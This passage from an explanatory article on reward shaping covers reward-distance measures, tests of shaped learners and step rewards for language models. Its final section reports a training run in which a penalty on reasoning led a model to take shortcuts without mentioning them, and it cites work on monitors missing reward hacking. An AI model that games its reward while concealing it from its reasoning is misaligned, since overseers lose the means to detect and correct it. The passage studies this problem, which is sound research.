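where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. If shaping raises Φ(s) by 1, the first term falls by 1, but so does the average of R(s, A, S′), which the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores positive scaling as well as potentials.

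"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" describes two rewards for a small grid world that have the same best policy if every move succeeds, but different best policies if the learner can slip. Testing trained learners only on the grid without slipping would not reveal this difference. The EPIC distance between the two rewards, which would be 0 if they were equivalent, is 0.27.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between the task reward and the changed reward limits how much task return the learner loses by following the best policy for the changed reward. The bound contains the factor 16K/(1 − γ), where K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For the corridor, that factor reaches 5,120, so the bound is useful only for very small distances.

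STARC is a family of distances with stronger guarantees. One version replaces the reward for each state and action with

average of [ R + γV(s′) ] − V(s),

where V is the value of a fixed policy under that same reward. It then scales both results to the same length and measures how far apart they are, from 0 to 2.

In the corridor, with the direct walk as the fixed policy, this gives zero for right and minus the action gap for left. The three gaps are 0.81, 1.71 and 1.9 under R. At c = 2, they are 1.35, 0.63 and 0.48. The distance from R grows with the bonus:

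| Shaping reward | STARC distance from R |
|---|---|
| Potentials of 0, 3 and 6 | 0 |
| Bonus with c = 1 | 0.27 |
| Bonus with c = 2 | 0.73 |
| Bonus with c = 3 | 1.24 |

The distance does not jump at 2.68, where the best policy changes, because it measures disagreement over all policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove two bounds on how much return the learner can lose under the first reward by switching to a policy that is at least as good under the second. As a share of the range between the best and worst returns, this loss is at most a constant times the distance, and for some switch it is at least another constant times the distance. EPIC has neither guarantee, and it can be above zero even for two rewards that rank all policies alike.

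They also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random problems with 32 states. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for this version of STARC.

### When the distances mislead

The EPIC distance depends on which steps the designer samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the task reward except near one rarely visited place, where it was higher than at the goal. On steps from a random policy, its EPIC distance was 0.017, smaller than the 0.036 of a learned reward that worked well. But learners trained on it had an average task return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for those trained on the task reward. Mixing in steps from an expert policy raised the distance to 0.397.

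The formula for EPIC also uses rewards for impossible steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate for such steps, and proposes a variant called DARD that relies on more realistic ones. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that both distances become unreliable when the designer has sampled only a small share of all steps. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start and end, but a learner that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of these steps. Their distance, SRRD, adds more averages to cope with the missing steps, and it was better at recognising rewards that came from the same agent.

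They object that STARC requires value functions, which can take as much computation to calculate as training a learner. This matters little for a small table, where the designer can calculate the values exactly. In larger tasks, the designer has to estimate STARC from samples, and the estimates can be far off. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues added a random potential to the task reward. The true distance between the two rewards is 0, but their estimate was 0.90. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly. They were 1.26 for a reward that added a second target and 1.71 for the negative of the task reward.

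*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends such distances when data with the true reward are available. Designers who shape a reward usually have such data, because they know both R and F.

### Testing the trained learner

In large tasks, the designer may have to judge the reward by the learner's behavior. The learner should train on R + F, but the designer should score it on R alone throughout training. Skalse, Howe and colleagues describe cases in which the true return and the training return both rise at first, then the true return collapses while the training return keeps rising.

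A low score on R can mean that F rewards the wrong behaviour or that the learner has not yet learned to maximise R + F. The designer can tell which by scoring a reference policy, such as a simple handwritten one, on both R and R + F. In the corridor with c = 3, the direct walk from state 1 has a task return of 8.1 and a shaped return of 16.2. A learner that goes back and forth has returns of 0 and 17.2. It scores higher than the reference on the shaped reward but lower on the task reward, so the two policies are a reversed pair and F is at fault. If it had scored lower on both, poor training would be the more likely cause.

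The episodes being compared should start in the same state. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward agrees with a person's ranking of behaviours, and proves that potential-based shaping preserves the reward's ranking of behaviours that have the same distribution of starting states. If the starting states differ, potential-based shaping can reverse the ranking. For example, if states 1, 2 and 3 have potentials of 0, 3 and 6, the return of the walk from state 3 falls from 10 to 4, below that of the walk from state 1, which stays at 8.1.

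Episode lengths and repeated visits help show what went wrong. Unusually long episodes suggest a loop or a bonus for every step, and unusually short ones suggest that a penalty has made a bad ending attractive. In a task without randomness or exploration, a learner that gets a reward only at the goal has no reason to visit a state twice. When moves can fail, some repeats are normal, so the designer needs to compare their number with that from a run without F.

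These tests should include runs with exploration turned off. Otherwise, a learner that turns back just before the goal may still have a perfect success rate, because random actions eventually take it there.

The run without the shaping reward F should use the same algorithm, settings and amount of training as the run with it, with several random seeds for each. The shaped learner may score higher on the original reward R even if F changed the best policy, because the learner without F may have learned almost nothing.

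The designer can get further evidence by training two learners from copies of the trained Q-table, one on R + F and one on R alone. If only the learner on R alone improves its task return, F was preventing the improvement. That learner needs enough training time, because its Q-values still include the old bonuses at first.

Gleave and colleagues point out that testing a trained learner shows only how it behaves in the test environment. Suppose the user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward is highest in A, then C, then B. The learner goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the learner goes to C, the state the user likes least.

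## Does the theory hold beyond tables?

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged however the learner stores its values. The proof adds up rewards along a path and doesn't use a Q-table, so it also covers a neural network, as long as the potential is bounded. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the best policy. The convergence proof for Q-learning and the equivalence between shaping and starting values both assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action.

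Bahrpeyma therefore separates three questions about safety: whether the best policy stays the same, whether training is stable, and whether the source of the added reward stays accurate in the states the learner comes to visit. Deriving the added reward from a potential guarantees only that the best policy stays the same.

### When states share parameters

A neural network computes all its Q-values from one set of adjustable numbers, called weights, so an update for one state also changes the values of other states. This breaks the convergence argument, which relies on each entry moving towards its own target without disturbing the rest.

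Sutton and Barto give an example with a single weight that also fits the corridor. Suppose the network's value for going right is w in state 2 and 2w in state 3. The step from 2 to 3 has no reward, so with γ = 0.9 its target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. If w is positive, the target is higher than the current value, so the update raises w, which raises the target too. With a step size of 0.5, each update of this step multiplies w by 1.4. Ten such updates raise w from 1 to about 29, although no return in the corridor exceeds 10.

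The step from 3 to G pulls w back, because its target is always 10. If the learner makes both updates equally often with small step sizes, w settles at 6.25. If more than five in six updates use the step from 2 to 3, w grows without limit. The values in a table would converge in both cases.

Shaping moves the targets by fixed amounts, so it doesn't change this limit of five in six, but it can change how well the network fits. At w = 6.25 the network's two values are 6.25 and 12.5. The correct values are 9 and 10, which no single weight can produce. A potential of 4 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere lowers the correct values to 5 and 10, which w = 5 produces exactly. This potential ranks states 2 and 3 in the wrong order, yet it helps this network. The choice of potential can therefore affect which policy a limited network learns, even though it doesn't change the best policy.

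The equivalence with starting values still holds if the designer adds Φ(s) to the network's output as a fixed term. The errors and weight changes are then the same as under shaping. Training the network beforehand until its outputs resemble Φ is different, because updates in one state also alter the starting values of states the learner has not reached.

### Stored and rescaled rewards

Neural-network versions of Q-learning usually store past steps with their rewards and train on random samples of them, which is called experience replay. This causes no problem if the potential is fixed, but if it changes, the stored data will mix rewards computed from different potentials.

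Suppose state 2 has a potential of 3, and the potential of state 3 rises from 6 to 10 during training. The learner stored its leftward steps from state 3 before the change and its rightward steps after it. Going right then has a shaped reward of 10 − 10 = 0, the reward minus the new potential. Going left has a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3 − 6 = −3.3, and if the best shaped Q-value in state 2 is 6, its target is −3.3 + 0.9 × 6 = 2.1. The learner therefore ranks left above right, although every reward was correct when the learner received it. If all the stored rewards used the same potential for state 3, whether 6 or 10, right would lead by 1.9.

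Bahrpeyma lists three requirements here. The two potentials in a shaping reward have to belong together, the stored reward has to be the one the learner received, and the network's targets should not drift for reasons unrelated to its own errors. No way of storing the rewards meets all three at no cost:

| What the program does | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Stores both potentials with each step | The rewards are faithful, but each sample mixes many potentials, as in the example |
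| Recomputes both with the current potential | The sample is consistent, but the original reward is lost and the targets move at every revision |
| Revises the potential only between training phases and empties the store | Approximately meets all three within a phase, but discards experience |
| Limits how fast the potential can change | The drift has a known limit but does not disappear |

Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing these options. PPO and other algorithms that train only on newly collected steps avoid the storage problem, but their reward still changes while they learn.

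Many programs also rescale rewards during training, for example by dividing them by their running standard deviation. Dividing by a fixed number is harmless, but if the divisor changes, the shaping rewards no longer cancel. Suppose the divisor is 2 when the learner enters state 3, which has a potential of 6, and 4 when it leaves. The learner gains 0.9 × 6/2 = 2.7 on entering and loses only 0.9 × 6/4 = 1.35, after discounting, on leaving. The error fades once the divisor settles. Large shaping rewards also raise the divisor and so shrink the task reward, so Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the shaping and task rewards separately, and perhaps normalising them separately too.

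Subtracting the average reward is riskier because it adds a constant to the reward at every step. In an undiscounted task with a reward of −1 per step, every reward becomes 0, so the agent has no reason to reach the goal.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, combined a changing potential with stored experience. They gave a vision-language model a short description of a task and two images of a simulated robot arm, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They trained a second network to predict the answers and used its score for each state, scaled to between 0 and 0.9, as the potential. The upper limit keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, as their earlier study recommended, and terminal states have a potential of zero. Whenever new answers arrived, the program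 retrained the potential and recomputed the shaping rewards in the stored experience.

Across seven tasks, 48% to 75% of the model's answers were correct, while always choosing the same image would score 49.5%. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, although the test showed every pair in both orders.

On the five tasks where the model beat that baseline, the learner still improved faster than with the goal reward alone, averaged over five runs. On the other two, it did slightly better. Adding the second network's score directly to the reward, instead of using it as a potential, interfered with learning on three of the first five tasks.

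Müller and Kudenko also replaced the vision-language model with a simulated one whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 learners on one task at each accuracy level. An accuracy of 60% was enough to speed up learning. When every answer was wrong, the learner still learned the task. It did worse than the unshaped learner at first but later overtook it, perhaps because the misleading reward made it explore more.

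Müller and Kudenko base their guarantee on the theorem for changing potentials. Bahrpeyma considers the guarantee unconfirmed because the theorem does not cover recomputed rewards, whether the program refreshes one potential or both. Müller and Kudenko's formula suggests that they refreshed both. That would make each sample consistent, but no theorem shows that training settles while the potential keeps changing.

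### Step rewards for language models

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses a single reward for the whole answer, which is as sparse as the corridor's reward at G. Two papers from 2026 add rewards for individual steps and use the potential theorem to explain them. Both build on GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

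In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained two models to write proofs in Lean, which are sequences of commands called tactics. If Lean accepts the proof, every tactic scores 1. If Lean rejects the proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. The program subtracts the group's success rate from each score and credits the result to the first token, or word fragment, of the tactic. It also adds the usual reward for the whole proof.

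The ideal potential would be the probability that the model completes the proof from its current state. This probability rises with every valid tactic and drops to zero at the first error. Kim and Yun do not know it and use the fixed scores instead, so they claim no guarantee. They show that, without discounting, the scores along any one proof can be written as differences of a potential, but this is true of any reward along a single path, including the corridor's bonus for steps right. A real potential gives a state the same value on every path, but here the same opening tactic scores 1 in a proof that succeeds and −0.05 in one that fails.

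The theorem also compares sums of rewards over whole paths, while this method evaluates each tactic by its own score. In the grid with lava, a learner that evaluated steps this way would walk into the lava, because that step has the higher immediate shaping reward. Kim and Yun tried adding later scores to each tactic's own, but training became unstable and the results were no better.

The table shows the share of problems solved within 64 attempts on two collections of mathematical problems:

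| Model and test | Before | Reward for whole proof only | With tactic scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

With 32 attempts, the tactic scores added 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points. These gains are small, and several are about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations.

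The average length of the proofs stayed stable, even though rewarding every tactic could encourage padding, since each extra tactic in an accepted proof earns another positive score. The training objective also divides by the length of the proof, which weakens this incentive. Useless steps are a problem in failed proofs too. In one, the model applied an assumption to nine pairs of numbers in a row and then used a tactic that could not handle the problem. The nine steps were valid, so they received only the smaller penalty.

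In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images and can run code, for example to enlarge part of a picture. The program prompts the model for an answer just before the code runs and again after the model has processed the result. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. The step reward is the second score minus the first, which is a potential difference with γ = 1 if the potential is the score of the model's current answer.

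Feng and colleagues call this a "soundness argument", not a guarantee. The program normalises the differences within each group and applies them to the whole answer instead of step by step. The early answer also only approximates the value of the state. The method also departs from the theorem by switching off the step reward when running the code turns a right answer into a wrong one, which leaves the penalty to the final-answer reward, and by measuring the difference from the model's own first answer instead of a fixed starting state. The step reward is 2 for a wrong answer followed by a right one and 0 for two right answers, so it alone favours a wrong first answer. Its low weight, 0.15 against 1 for the final answer, limits this incentive.

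The trained model averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, against 63.7% for the best earlier model of the same type. Feng and colleagues also trained a version on the sum of the two scores. A model can raise that sum by writing down its answer before running any code, whether or not the code helps. This version's training score rose fastest at first but ended below that of a model trained only on final answers. It averaged 67.5% on five benchmarks, against 72.0% for the model trained on the difference. Its outputs also stayed the longest, while training on the difference shortened outputs by about a tenth. Like the BattleCity rule, the sum rewards being in a good position, whereas the difference rewards only reaching it.

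### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps people check how they solved a task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (a form of reward hacking) to this reasoning. Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives further details, which Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model.

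During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled and mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

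As in the corridor, the learner adapted to the reward it received, and that reward did not match what the designers cared about. Suppose a shortcut earns 10, an honest solution earns 8, and mentioning a shortcut brings a penalty of 3. A shortcut then earns 7 if the learner mentions it and 10 if it doesn't, so the best policy is to take the shortcut and say nothing. If the penalty applied to taking the shortcut instead, any penalty above 2 would make the honest solution best.

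The two cases differ in the purpose of the added reward. In the corridor the task reward is correct, so a good shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The language model's task reward already favoured shortcuts, so a useful penalty has to change the best policy. A potential-based penalty would have left the shortcut as attractive as before. Nobody can work out the language model's best policy by hand, so the 36.4% measures only how far one run had gone. People can catch a corridor learner that turns back before G by watching its path, but the language model's penalty removed some of the evidence they would use to notice the fault. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

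*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that penalising the shortcuts a monitor detects can also go wrong, because the model may learn shortcuts that the monitor misses. Instead of applying a penalty, its method confines what the model learns from flagged attempts to a separate set of parameters and removes those parameters after training. In tests with small models and simple monitors, this could also prevent shortcuts that the monitor was unable to detect.
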